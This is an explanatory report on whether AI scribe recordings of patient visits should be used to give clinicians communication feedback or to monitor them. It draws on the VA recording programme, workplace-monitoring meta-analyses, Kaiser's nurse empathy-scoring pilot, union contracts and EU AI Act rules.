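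The complaints about veterans are allegations, not findings of an investigation, and concern the feedback programme, which began with real patients in 2013. In written answers to the union, enclosed with the letter, the programme said that veterans volunteered after receiving an information sheet and that an ethics board had classed the work as quality improvement rather than research. The answers do not mention signed patient consent forms, though patients in the 2017–2019 evaluation did sign them.

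The union also argued that recording changed employees' working conditions. The programme replied that it gave clinicians no new duties and didn't affect their pay. The union's contract with the VA required mutual consent before anyone electronically recorded a conversation between an employee and a department official, but the programme noted that patients aren't officials. This may have been right under the contract, but it was a narrow answer to clinicians who were worried about being recorded at all.

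The enclosed information sheet for clinicians included an exception to the promise of confidentiality. The programme could disclose identifiable audio if it showed illegal behaviour or a flagrant violation of VA standards, giving violence and sexual assault as examples. Few people would want such a recording kept secret, but the exception made "never punitive" a slight overstatement, and clinicians deserve to hear about it in advance. Patients had no right to the recordings they had made, because a federal law on quality assurance records kept the recordings confidential.

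According to company web pages among the enclosures, Weiner and Schwartz had also founded a firm that sent undercover actors to assess clinicians. The people who developed the method also evaluated it. That doesn't make the VA results wrong, but a test by an independent team would be valuable.

### Getting used to the recorder

Coffman's letter described damage to trust between doctors and patients as impossible to measure. In a later companion study, *Implementation of a patient-collected audio recording audit & feedback quality improvement program*, Ball, Weiner and colleagues (2021) tried to find out how people felt about the recordings. They collected 800 surveys from patients and 214 from clinicians, held 12 focus groups and interviewed 30 managers and other leaders at the six sites.

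Among patients who chose to record their visit, 91 percent were comfortable doing so, but this figure leaves out those who did not take part. Only 11 patients wrote down something they disliked. One commented, "Even though it's not spying, still feels like it is," and another had felt nervous talking about sex.

Clinicians, who mostly had no choice, were less comfortable with being recorded. In each year of the survey, just over 62 percent agreed that they felt comfortable. About three-quarters thought the benefits were clear, and over half said the feedback had changed how they practised. At most 77 clinicians from a pool of 666 answered in any year, so clinicians with strong feelings either way may be overrepresented.

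In the first focus groups, clinicians worried that they "were being graded" or that someone might take their words out of context. One felt less able to speak frankly with long-standing patients. By the third year, clinicians more often said they forgot about the recorder. Managers noticed more distrust among nurses than among doctors, including a fear that recordings could lead to discipline. One manager thought this eased once nurses saw how general the results were.

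This is encouraging, but Ball and colleagues found no measurable rise in comfort in their surveys. At three of the six sites, nobody attended both rounds of focus groups, so some of the change between rounds may reflect different participants. The colleague who promoted the programme at each site also led its focus groups, which may have discouraged complaints about it.

Some clinicians had good reason to remain wary, because one leader suggested making participation "a condition of employment". Feedback might still have been private and formative under such a rule, but clinicians at sites that let them opt in or out would have lost their remaining choice.

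Recording can also change the visit itself. One doctor found it hard to postpone a patient's extra problems while being recorded, because "I expect I have to have an ideal visit," so the visits probably ran longer. Several patients thought their doctors were more thorough, and one described hers as "more on her toes". These effects might help the patient whose visit is recorded but make other patients wait longer.

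Weiner and colleagues found no sign that clinicians did better when a patient revealed the recorder. The odds of asking about a red flag were almost identical either way (odds ratio 0.98, interval 0.87 to 1.11). This suggests that seeing the recorder didn't inflate the scores, but every clinician knew that any patient might be recording, so the comparison can't show how they would have behaved if no patients were. The researchers also didn't randomise which patients revealed the recorder.

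Ekstrom describes research on filmed visits: some studies found little effect on how people interacted, while others found real changes. Doctors might forget an AI scribe more easily than a patient's hidden recorder, because the scribe is there every day. But a doctor who learns that her employer is scoring the recordings could quickly start noticing the scribe again.

### Coaches who watch the visit

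A coach can give more personal help than a group discussion can. In *Acceptability and feasibility of video-based coaching to enhance clinicians' communication skills*, 23 clinicians at two primary care clinics in Houston agreed to let a coach watch their visits by webcam from a nearby room. Patients also had to consent, and clinicians could exclude any visit they considered unsuitable.

While watching, the coach marked moments that had gone well or badly, then spent about half an hour cutting them into short clips. The coach and clinician met the same day for around 15 minutes. They first discussed what the clinician wanted to work on, then watched the clips and practised through role play. The coach gave no more than two tips, such as asking "What questions do you have today?" instead of waiting for the patient to speak up.

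The coaches, who were neither clinicians nor managers, trained for three to four months, partly in how to give criticism without threatening a doctor's self-respect. Their script included the line "You're the medical expert. I'm just the communication coach". Clinicians gave the coaching average ratings of 6.4 to 6.8 out of 7, and 91 percent would probably or definitely recommend it. But the study didn't measure whether their communication improved, and 15 of the 23 clinicians had only one session.

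*A Physician Communication Coaching Program* (McDaniel, DeCaporale-Ryan and Fogarty) describes a pilot at the University of Rochester in which a coach sat in on 75 visits by 12 physicians instead of recording them. The coach wrote each physician a detailed report and spent an hour discussing it with them. Half the physicians had high patient satisfaction scores and half had low ones, but the coach didn't know which were which. The physicians checked the patient's understanding in only 23 percent of visits. One physician learned from the report that "I did a lot of teaching, but did not always elicit patients' concerns."

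All the physicians who rated the coaching found it useful or very useful. The pilot had no second round of observation, so, as McDaniel and colleagues acknowledge, further research is needed to establish whether the coaching had any effect. The programme also required four hours of observation per physician before the coach wrote any feedback. Software that found the relevant clips could greatly reduce that time, even if it never scored anyone.

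### Why feedback sometimes makes people worse

The VA's gain of about five percentage points is close to what we would expect from feedback in other parts of medicine. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, updated in 2026, reviews 292 randomised trials published up to June 2020, just before the VA results came out. In the 177 trials that compared feedback with no feedback, the median improvement in desired practice was 2.7 percentage points. The average was 6.2 points in an analysis that gave more weight to larger trials.

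Most of these trials dealt with prescribing or ordering tests. It is much easier to tell whether a doctor prescribed an antibiotic than whether she responded well to a worried patient, so feedback on conversation might work less well. It might also work better, since doctors rarely get feedback on how they talk with patients.

Despite the average improvement, at least a quarter of the outcomes in the Cochrane review showed no improvement or got worse. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 comparisons, involving 23,663 observations, from research outside medicine. Feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person ahead of about 66 percent of those who got none. But performance fell in more than a third of the comparisons.

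Neither chance alone nor whether the feedback was positive or negative could explain those failures, so an employer can't avoid the problem just by giving positive feedback. As the Houston coaching study summarises Kluger and DeNisi's theory, feedback works by drawing attention to the gap between what someone does and what they should do, and its effect depends partly on whether it concentrates on the task or threatens the person's self-esteem. If that theory is right, telling a doctor "You asked about her eyesight before she had finished describing the pain" should help more than giving an empathy score of 2.8, because the doctor then knows what to do differently.

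The Cochrane review also found larger effects when feedback covered the individual's own work, came from a colleague the recipient already knew, and included a specific plan for improvement. In the VA programme, a colleague the clinicians knew gave the feedback, but mostly showed them anonymised cases from the whole group. Sending clinicians their own results might have achieved more, although they feared individual results. The programme also averaged fewer than seven recordings per clinician, too few for a reliable individual score. An AI scribe would provide enough recordings, and a clinic could send each clinician's results to that clinician alone.

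Feedback also tended to have larger effects when it compared people with top performers. Such comparisons could be useful for prescribing, but they are riskier for conversation skills because current software might rank the wrong doctors highest.

It's unclear how often clinicians need feedback. Trials that repeated it had smaller effects, which surprised the reviewers, but this comparison was between different trials, and researchers may have repeated feedback mainly for problems that were hard to fix. Clinicians and leaders in the VA programme thought old habits would return if the feedback stopped, but few leaders expected to pay for it from their own budgets. All activity ended when COVID-19 arrived, so the evaluation never tested whether the benefits lasted.

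### AI feedback on real visits

A PubMed search found no trial up to 2026 that used AI to analyse real patient visits, gave clinicians the results and measured whether their later visits improved. A single search could have missed one, but such a trial would be important enough to attract attention.

The closest studies used simulated patients or stopped before giving any feedback. In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Chatbot Providing Real-Time Feedback in Communication Training*, physicians in Tübingen, Germany, had typed conversations with AI-simulated patients and received comments during them. It was designed to test whether the training was feasible and acceptable. *AI-generated Feedback Following Social Robotic Virtual Patient Interactions and Medical Student Performance* compared 61 medical students in Stockholm who received AI feedback after interviewing a robot patient with 54 who didn't.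 The researchers assigned students by hospital site rather than at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

In *Leveraging LLM to identify missed information in patient-physician communication*, researchers ran a language model on 110 old recordings of real visits by patients with colds to find information that the doctors had missed. This is close to what the VA coders did by hand, but the five doctors in the recordings didn't get feedback from this analysis as part of a trial.

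A trial modelled on the VA study would be a practical way to fill this gap. A health system could keep the signed consent, the private results and the trusted colleague, and replace only the human coders with software. It could then randomly assign clinics, ideally dozens, to start at different times. People who didn't know which clinics had started would need to score a sample of the visits, because clinicians might learn to get better results from the software without getting better at listening.

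AI scribes already record the visits that a feedback trial would need, but the clinics using them have barely begun to study the conversations. None of the scribe rollouts in Ekstrom's review measured communication with a validated instrument, so they can't show whether communication between doctors and patients improved or worsened.

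## Arguments, studies and rules on monitoring clinicians

A clinic that already records visits for its notes can use the recordings to score its clinicians without putting anything new in the exam room. There seems to be no documented case of an employer using an AI scribe's recordings to decide a clinician's pay or job, though unreported cases could exist because personnel decisions are mostly private. In the closest known example, software rated the empathy of nurses on Kaiser Permanente's telephone advice lines for some months in 2024.

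### From drafting notes to scoring doctors

In *Medical AI and Clinician Surveillance*, an essay in the New England Journal of Medicine, Cohen, Ajunwa and Parikh (2025) explain how a tool that helps doctors could also be used to monitor them. Software that processes everything a doctor says can, for example, count how often her recommendations depart from the hospital's guidelines. It could also identify "efficiency outliers", who see fewer patients because they talk with them for longer than the employer would like. This especially worries Cohen and colleagues because some employers have already ended the contracts of physicians who didn't meet expectations about visit time.

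The last step in the argument is that the purpose of monitoring can change. A hospital might start measuring time per patient, or how far doctors involve patients in decisions, to improve care, and later use the same numbers to evaluate doctors or adjust their pay. HIPAA wouldn't prevent this, because it treats both uses as health care operations. The argument also applies to written communication. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Medical AI and Clinician Surveillance*, a short summary of the essay, AI that monitors online messages could track clinicians' "responsiveness, tone, and diagnostic reasoning".

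All of this concerns what employers could do, and some of it doesn't depend on scribes. An employer can often learn how long visits last from the scheduling system. A transcript could also show why a 40-minute visit ran over, for example because the patient had just learned that she had cancer. That could save the doctor from a reprimand if the doctor's manager considers the reason as well as the length.

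The point about guidelines is stronger, because software could easily penalise the better doctor. A doctor who doesn't raise the insulin dose because her patient can't afford more insulin may have a good reason to depart from a guideline. The coders in the veterans' programme would have recognised this, but software that simply counts departures would score her the same as a doctor who forgot.

### The case for letting employers look

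Patients can reasonably ask that someone check their doctors' work. A patient with headaches, for example, can't easily tell whether her doctor asked the questions a good doctor would ask. Hospitals and licensing boards can act on poor care only if they learn about it, and charts often don't show what a doctor failed to ask.

Private, voluntary feedback doesn't fully meet this claim. Suppose 60 of a hospital's 100 doctors sign up, but the ten weakest communicators join at only half the overall rate. Three of those ten would get feedback, which they might not act on, and nobody would learn anything about the other seven.

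The best reply is that an employer can find dangerous care without scoring every clinician's warmth. It can investigate complaints, send an observer or ask trained people to listen to a sample of visits. Current scores also couldn't reliably identify the weakest doctors, so scoring would do little to protect patients. But this second point will weaken if the software improves. If a tool could reliably find doctors who ignore a patient's chest pain, a hospital that refused to use it would have trouble justifying that decision to the patient's family.

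The employer's case also assumes that people work better when someone is measuring them. Psychologists have tested this in other workplaces for decades.

### What monitoring does in other workplaces

Electronic performance monitoring is an employer's use of technology to record and assess how staff work. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, cover much of the research. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples of workers and experimental volunteers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), a draft, combined 73 samples with 17,512 people. The two probably share many studies, so they aren't independent confirmation of each other.

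| Outcome | Siegel and colleagues (95% interval) | Ravid and colleagues (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) |
| Stress | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | Not reported |
| Feeling that privacy was invaded | Not reported | 0.34 (0.04 to 0.64) |

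The numbers are correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Most are small. If an employer monitored half its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54 percent of the monitored half had above-average stress, compared with 46 percent of the rest. Monitoring is supposed to prevent counterproductive behaviour, which includes working less than agreed and wasting the employer's resources.

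In the draft by Ravid and colleagues, monitoring had a small positive correlation (0.11) with performance of the main task, but none with wider contributions such as helping colleagues. People may do slightly more of what their employer measures, so a clinic that measured interruptions might reduce them without improving diagnoses.

König (2024), in *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, reviews the wider research and similarly finds no overall effect on performance, but slightly more strain and slightly worse attitudes to the job. König suggests that the averages may be small because opposing effects cancel out. A nurse might work harder because her manager is watching, but also put in less effort because she resents being watched.

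### Monitoring to develop staff or to control them

Monitoring could plausibly do less harm when its purpose is to help the worker, as supporters of private feedback would expect, but the meta-analyses include too few studies to test this well. In the draft by Ravid and colleagues, monitoring for appraisal or profit was associated with worse attitudes to work (−0.20). Monitoring for development was associated with better ones (0.20), but the result for development came from only three samples and its interval ran from −0.26 to 0.61. None of the developmental studies measured stress. Siegel and colleagues found too few developmental studies to analyse stress or job satisfaction, and only two that measured performance.

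Individual studies disagree about whether the purpose of monitoring matters. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024) found no apparent link between supportive monitoring and poor health or well-being, but a much stronger link for disciplinary monitoring. Siegel, König and Jörg, in *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, surveyed blue-collar workers at 29 German organisations and found that more monitoring went with more stress, whether or not workers thought its purpose was developmental. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance*, followed 223 employees in China and linked both developmental and preventive monitoring to better performance. Surveys like these can't easily separate cause from effect, since a worker who already distrusts her manager may assume that monitoring is meant to find fault with her.

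In the 2022 meta-analysis, monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress and −0.31 with job satisfaction in studies where the system gave workers feedback, compared with −0.02 and −0.10 in studies where it didn't. Performance targets were also associated with lower satisfaction. These are comparisons between different studies, and the workers who got feedback may have had more stressful jobs to begin with. Still, the results suggest that sending doctors their scores could do harm, even if the clinic means well.

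The evidence for giving workers some control is better. In the draft by Ravid and colleagues, people who had more say over how and when they were monitored had better attitudes (0.24) and thought the monitoring fairer (0.26). People who were told more about the monitoring also had better attitudes (0.24), while more invasive monitoring was associated with worse performance (−0.22). A clinic would therefore do better to let doctors switch off the scoring and see exactly what it records than to rely on telling them that its purpose is developmental.

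### How far the results apply to clinics

Doctors' work is very different from most of the work in these studies. In one experiment, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. The field studies were mostly in call centres, where work is standardised and already heavily monitored. Half of the studies in the 2022 meta-analysis dated from 2009 or earlier. Siegel and colleagues also left out studies of electronic hand-hygiene monitoring in clinics, because handwashing is a single, well-defined behaviour. The exclusion was reasonable, but it removed much of the research on health workers.

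The stress result probably applies to clinics better than the performance result does. It was stronger in real workplaces (0.16) than in laboratories (0.00), where participants had no career at stake. Performance often meant speed or the number of corrected entries, which is weak evidence of whether a doctor will listen better. The studies also involved no patients who might speak less freely because of the recording.

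Clinicians might react more strongly to monitoring than call-centre workers because they are used to more autonomy, or less strongly because a good doctor is harder to replace. There don't appear to be any surveys on how clinicians would feel about an employer scoring them from scribe recordings. Clinicians in the veterans' programme had mixed feelings about being recorded, even with a promise that nobody would use the results for discipline. Doctors whose scores affected their pay would probably be even less comfortable.

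### Nurses on the telephone

Kaiser's advice nurses answer calls from patients who may need anything from reassurance to an ambulance. According to The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026), Kaiser began testing an AI tool in summer 2024 that assessed empathy and tone in the voices of nurses and patients. Nurses signed a petition asking for patient privacy, more transparency and room for professional judgement. The test ended that November, but union representatives heard that managers might bring the tool back.

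One nurse said the AI "would grade us wrong all the time". That fits the poor results of similar software on real visits, although Kaiser hasn't published the tool's accuracy. Kaiser also declined to say whether patients knew that AI was evaluating them.

The nurses have complained for longer about pressure to keep calls short. Seven current and former nurses told The Markup that managers criticise nurses who spend more than 15 minutes on a call, and that call time counts towards a monthly score. Another nurse told KFF Health News of an unwritten 12-minute limit. Kaiser says it doesn't use average call time to assess performance. But National Nurses United, a nurses' union, quotes a "verbal warning" memo in which Kaiser criticised a nurse's calls as too long. The denial is hard to reconcile with that memo unless Kaiser has since changed its practice.

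Some of the nurses' stories closely match the "efficiency outliers" argument. One nurse wanted to comfort an elderly woman who had just received a terminal cancer diagnosis, but cut the conversation short for fear of a lower score. Others said that calls with interpreters often take half an hour or more, so a time limit that ignored language would count against nurses who help patients who need them.

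These accounts come from nurses whose union was about to negotiate a contract, and a 2024 public records request found no complaints from Kaiser patients to the state regulator about call times. The lack of complaints is fairly weak reassurance, because a patient whose nurse was brisk has no way of knowing that the nurse wanted to stay on the line. The dispute was still going in September 2026, when *Kaiser nurses push back on AI monitoring of call times* (Twenter, 2026) reported objections during the contract talks.

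### What unions have asked for and won

Unions object mostly to surveillance and loss of judgement, and less to scribes themselves. Jamie Brown, president of the Michigan Nurses Association, told a federal hearing that many tools sold as improving care actually "track the activities of healthcare workers like me" (Becker's Hospital Review, *Why some nurses see AI as workplace 'surveillance'*). But when the New York health system Northwell introduced the AI scribe Abridge, a staffer at the union 1199SEIU told Long Island Press (2025) that members were unsure it would lighten their work, but hopeful.

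The Markup reports that six in ten of the more than 2,000 nurses in a 2024 National Nurses United survey didn't trust their employer to put patient safety first when using AI. Nurses who answer a union's survey about AI may be more worried than most, but this much distrust could still make it hard for a hospital to convince nurses that scores are only for learning.

Unions have so far won contract terms that give them information and a say more often than a ban. The most detailed example is Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025), which covers a different group of unions from the advice nurses'. It requires Kaiser to tell the union about any new AI for monitoring productivity or performance, but doesn't forbid using the results for discipline. A joint task force may discuss performance evaluation and "corrective action". Disputes over the notice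 requirement go through local contracts, outside the national agreement's procedures.

Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, call this a landmark agreement. They watched the negotiations, in which a special group spent more than 150 hours on AI. The agreement gives workers unusual access to decisions about technology, through a task force with five members from each side, but on monitoring it gives clinicians little more than advance warning. Beforehand, Kochan had presented both sides with a framework for involving workers, so the assessment isn't entirely detached.

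A proposal from negotiations at Kaleida Health in New York goes further. 1199SEIU's *Technology, Artificial Intelligence, and Automation* (2025) would commit the employer not to use AI "solely for the purpose of monitoring employee actions or imposing discipline", with an exception for security. This might not protect clinicians who use AI scribes. A scribe's main purpose is to write notes, so an employer could argue that "solely" allows it to use the recordings for discipline as well. A clearer clause would bar the employer from using any recording, transcript or score from the scribe in decisions about pay or discipline, whatever the software's main purpose.

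Other contracts govern whether hospitals can introduce AI at all. Nurses at Mission Hospital in North Carolina won contract language in 2024 that bars the hospital from using AI without union approval, according to the union's account in Healthcare Brew. Kane, executive director of the New York State Nurses Association, writes that nurses at Northwell's South Shore University Hospital gained the right to review AI before it is introduced, a first for the state. In November 2026, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* reported that nurses at Allegheny General Hospital had also won AI protections.

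Approval rights are powerful, but they apply before a tool is adopted, so they don't by themselves prevent a later change in its purpose. A union might approve an AI scribe because it saves members an hour of typing, then find months later that the vendor has added a communication score. For the union to have a say over the score, the contract would have to treat it as a new technology. Most US doctors don't bargain collectively, so they would have to negotiate such terms in individual contracts or rely on hospital policy, which the hospital can usually change.

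### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act bans some monitoring of staff and regulates much of the rest. Since 2 February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, such as their face or voice. A hospital in the EU that used a tool like Kaiser's to judge nurses' feelings from their tone would probably break this rule. A vendor might argue that empathy is a behaviour, not an emotion, and a court might have to decide.

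The ban probably doesn't cover a language model that rates empathy from a transcript alone, because written words aren't biometric data. It also doesn't cover measuring talking time, because that doesn't involve inferring emotion. Two products could therefore give a doctor the same empathy score, even though only the one that analysed her voice was illegal.

The exception for medical and safety reasons doesn't cover a use simply because it takes place in a hospital. It applies much more clearly to a device that helps treat patients than to one that grades doctors. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which don't bind courts, also accept emotion recognition for an employee's own training if the results don't reach human resources staff and can't affect assessment or promotion. Under that reading, whether a tool is legal can depend on whether it is used to train employees or to evaluate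 them.

The EU AI Act classes AI that an employer uses to monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, even if it infers no emotions. Employers may use it, but the act requires human oversight and record-keeping, and they must tell workers and their representatives beforehand. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, so a hospital should confirm which date applies before buying.

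An AI scribe that only drafts notes isn't in this employment category. A clinic that repurposes one to score staff can take on the maker's legal duties, including showing that the system meets the act's standards. This should discourage managers from casually feeding old transcripts into a scoring tool.

Works councils, which represent employees inside a company, give staff in several EU countries another safeguard. German employers must involve the works council when they introduce monitoring systems, and the council can block certain changes, as Siegel, König and Jörg explain. German courts apply this rule to technology capable of monitoring staff, whatever the employer intends, so an employer couldn't avoid it by calling an AI scribe a documentation tool. In Siegel, König and Jörg's survey, the link between monitoring and stress was just as strong where workers thought their council had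 more influence. Councils may still help by preventing some monitoring, which that comparison wouldn't show.

US federal law has no similar ban on inferring workers' emotions. The Markup reports that California legislators were considering one in July 2026, after the governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have required employers to warn workers before using automated systems to discipline or evaluate them.

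### Peer review and malpractice suits in the United States

American hospitals have long had committees of doctors review their colleagues' mistakes. State laws generally keep these committees' records out of malpractice suits, so that reviewers can be frank without helping a patient's lawyer. This peer-review privilege varies by state but usually protects what the committee produces, not records that exist independently. It might cover a communication score that a clinic computed for its committee, but it would not cover the recording. If the clinic also put the score on a manager's dashboard or used it to set bonuses, its claim to the privilege would be weaker.

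The peer-review privilege protects the review process more than the doctor under review, who can still lose her right to practise at the hospital. It also prevents an injured patient from seeing what the committee concluded. Federal courts have been reluctant to apply it in discrimination cases. In *Virmani v. Novant Health* (2001), an appeals court allowed a doctor who alleged discrimination to obtain the hospital's peer-review records. A doctor who thought software had scored her lower because of her accent might use the same reasoning to see her colleagues' scores.

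Recordings are more exposed in lawsuits. In *Always On*, an article for the malpractice insurer ProAssurance, Byrne (2025) warns that if a system keeps the full audio, it "will undoubtedly be discoverable", meaning that the other side in a lawsuit can demand it. Even a minor mismatch between the audio and the note could cast doubt on the whole medical record or suggest that the doctor didn't check the draft properly. Byrne sees little reason to keep the audio once an accurate note is in the chart. Clinics should write a deletion policy and follow it consistently, partly to avoid accusations of destroying evidence.

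This is sensible advice for an insurer, but it is one-sided. A recording can show whether a doctor warned a patient about a drug's side effects, so it can help either the doctor or an injured patient. A clinic also can't always rely on a deletion policy, because it generally has to preserve relevant evidence once it expects a lawsuit.

Early deletion also conflicts with fair evaluation. If a doctor loses a bonus because software counted too many interruptions, she needs the audio to show that half of them were her saying "yes, go on". She can't appeal properly six months later if the clinic deleted the recordings after a week, but keeping them for appeals also preserves evidence for malpractice suits. Using the scores only for feedback mostly avoids this problem, since the doctor can check her score the same day, before the recording is deleted.

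### Who holds the scores

A clinic has several realistic ways to control individual scores. The designs below are simplified, and a hospital could change one feature without changing the rest.

| Design | Who sees individual scores | Who can delete them | Is use voluntary? | Does the contract bar evaluative use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private dashboard | The clinician | The clinician | Yes | Yes |
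| Coaching | The clinician and a coach | The clinician | Yes | Yes, except for serious harm |
| Group reports | A small analysis team, and the clinician on request | The team, on a fixed schedule | No | Yes, except for serious harm |
| Independent review | The clinician and a reviewer outside management | The reviewer, after any appeal | No | No, but a person must first confirm a serious concern |
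| Manager's dashboard | The clinician and managers | The employer | No | No |

A private dashboard, which only the clinician can see, gives her the most freedom to learn. She can look at her worst visit of the week without wondering who else has seen it. But the employer learns almost nothing about individual performance. It could count how many doctors open their results, but it couldn't tell whether a particular doctor is ignoring a serious problem.

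The right to delete matters because a contract binds only the people who sign it. The hospital can promise never to use a score against its doctor, but a patient's lawyer can still demand any score that exists. Routine deletion protects her better than that promise. Her right to delete needs to stop when a patient complains or a lawsuit looks likely, or she could erase evidence of harm.

A coach can tell the doctor about things the number doesn't measure. The coach may also hear something dangerous, so the contract should state what the coach has to report. "Serious harm" is too vague on its own. Sexual misconduct or working while drunk would clearly count, but being regularly curt with frightened patients probably wouldn't. A curt doctor's patients depend on her deciding to change, and if she never volunteers for coaching, nobody will suggest it.

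Group reports are close to the veterans' design. They reach doctors who wouldn't volunteer, and they let a hospital see when its clinicians as a group are missing something. But an average can hide one doctor's poor result. In a department of 20, suppose 19 doctors miss 45 percent of the warning signs that patients mention and one misses 80 percent. The department's average is just under 47 percent, which wouldn't alarm anyone. In a clinic with two doctors, by contrast, each can work out the other's score from the average.

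**Independent review** is meant to catch that one doctor without giving managers everyone's scores. Software could flag specific failures, such as a patient reporting chest pain and getting no response, and a trained reviewer could listen to the recording before telling anyone. False alarms would create a lot of work. If 100 doctors each see 28 patients a week and record 59 percent of the visits, they produce about 79,000 recordings in a 48-week year. If the software wrongly flagged one recording in a thousand, the reviewer would have to listen to about 79 recordings a year of doctors who had done nothing seriously wrong.

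That might be acceptable for chest pain but absurd for warmth. The hospital would have to keep flagged audio until any appeal ended, which would expose it to legal risk, and doctors would know that someone might be listening. The hospital could still offer a private dashboard as well, provided the two systems didn't share scores.

A manager's dashboard appears to offer the most accountability, since the person who sees a problem can act on it. It protects the employer's ability to supervise, but gives the clinician almost no protection beyond whatever appeal the employer allows. It also depends most heavily on accurate scores, which current tools can't supply. If doctors left the scribe off for difficult conversations, the manager's scores would cover mainly the easy visits.
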